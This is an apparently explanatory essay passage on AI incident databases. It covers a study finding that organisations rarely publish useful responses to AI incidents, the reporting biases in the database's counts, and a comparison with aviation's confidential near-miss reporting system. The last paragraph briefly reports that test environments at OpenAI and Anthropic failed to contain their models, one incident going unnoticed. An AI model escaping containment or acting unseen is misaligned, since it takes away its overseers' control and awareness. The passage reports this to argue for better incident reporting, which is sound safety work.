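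Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked more closely at how organisations respond. They analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports from the same database, then read the reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged a public response. The editors tagged 163 reports, but 97 per cent did not meet the database's definition of an official response. Many recorded what victims, parents or politicians did. Only five were official statements that a developer or operator issued on its own initiative, including Microsoft's blog post about its abusive chatbot Tay and Google's statement about historical errors in Gemini's images. The organisations promised to improve, but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

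Incidents were no more likely to receive a response when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had developed and operated the system in almost 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those that received a response. Who suffered the harm may matter more. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month of harming another organisation, but responded to the Tay incident with a blog post. Courts and existing laws led to some of the clearer changes. The Detroit police, for example, tightened their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. These comparisons involve very few cases, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

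Organisations do make changes that the database misses. Its entry on the Epic sepsis model records the company's reaction, which was that hospitals could tailor the model themselves. Epic replaced the model the following year, but that change does not appear as an official response. The findings of the two studies are compatible if companies often withdraw or repair a system under pressure but rarely publish an explanation that others could use. Critics of the database have similarly pointed out that most news reports lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid the same fault.

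The database's counts are also a poor guide to which failures are common. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, almost all the reports are in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds each. One submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when they ran out of time. If one fault happens 1,000 times and 1 per cent of cases reach the database, while another happens 50 times and 40 per cent do, the database will contain 10 examples of the first and 20 of the second. The rarer fault will then look twice as common.

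### What aviation learns from near misses

Aviation inspired the AI Incident Database, but aviation has investigators as well as records. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board examines the wreckage, the flight recorders and the airline's procedures, then publishes the causes. The editors of an AI incident database usually have only the information that journalists could find.

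Aviation also collects reports of near misses, partly because of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

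The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, gives pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew a confidential way to report safety incidents. NASA runs it, but the Federal Aviation Administration is the body that can punish them. NASA's analysts may telephone a reporter for details. They then remove the names and send an alert if others could be in danger. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

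AI has no widely used equivalent. An employee who notices a near miss can tell a manager, and in some cases a regulator or a journalist, but not a neutral body that would remove the company's name and warn its competitors. Such a body would be harder to build for AI than for aviation, because many airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, while AI developers use different internal software and guard it as a trade secret. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both had test environments that failed to contain their models, and a short anonymous alert could have prompted every developer to check its network logs. Someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the signal in May as a near miss, and nobody could have reported Anthropic's January incident because nobody had noticed it.
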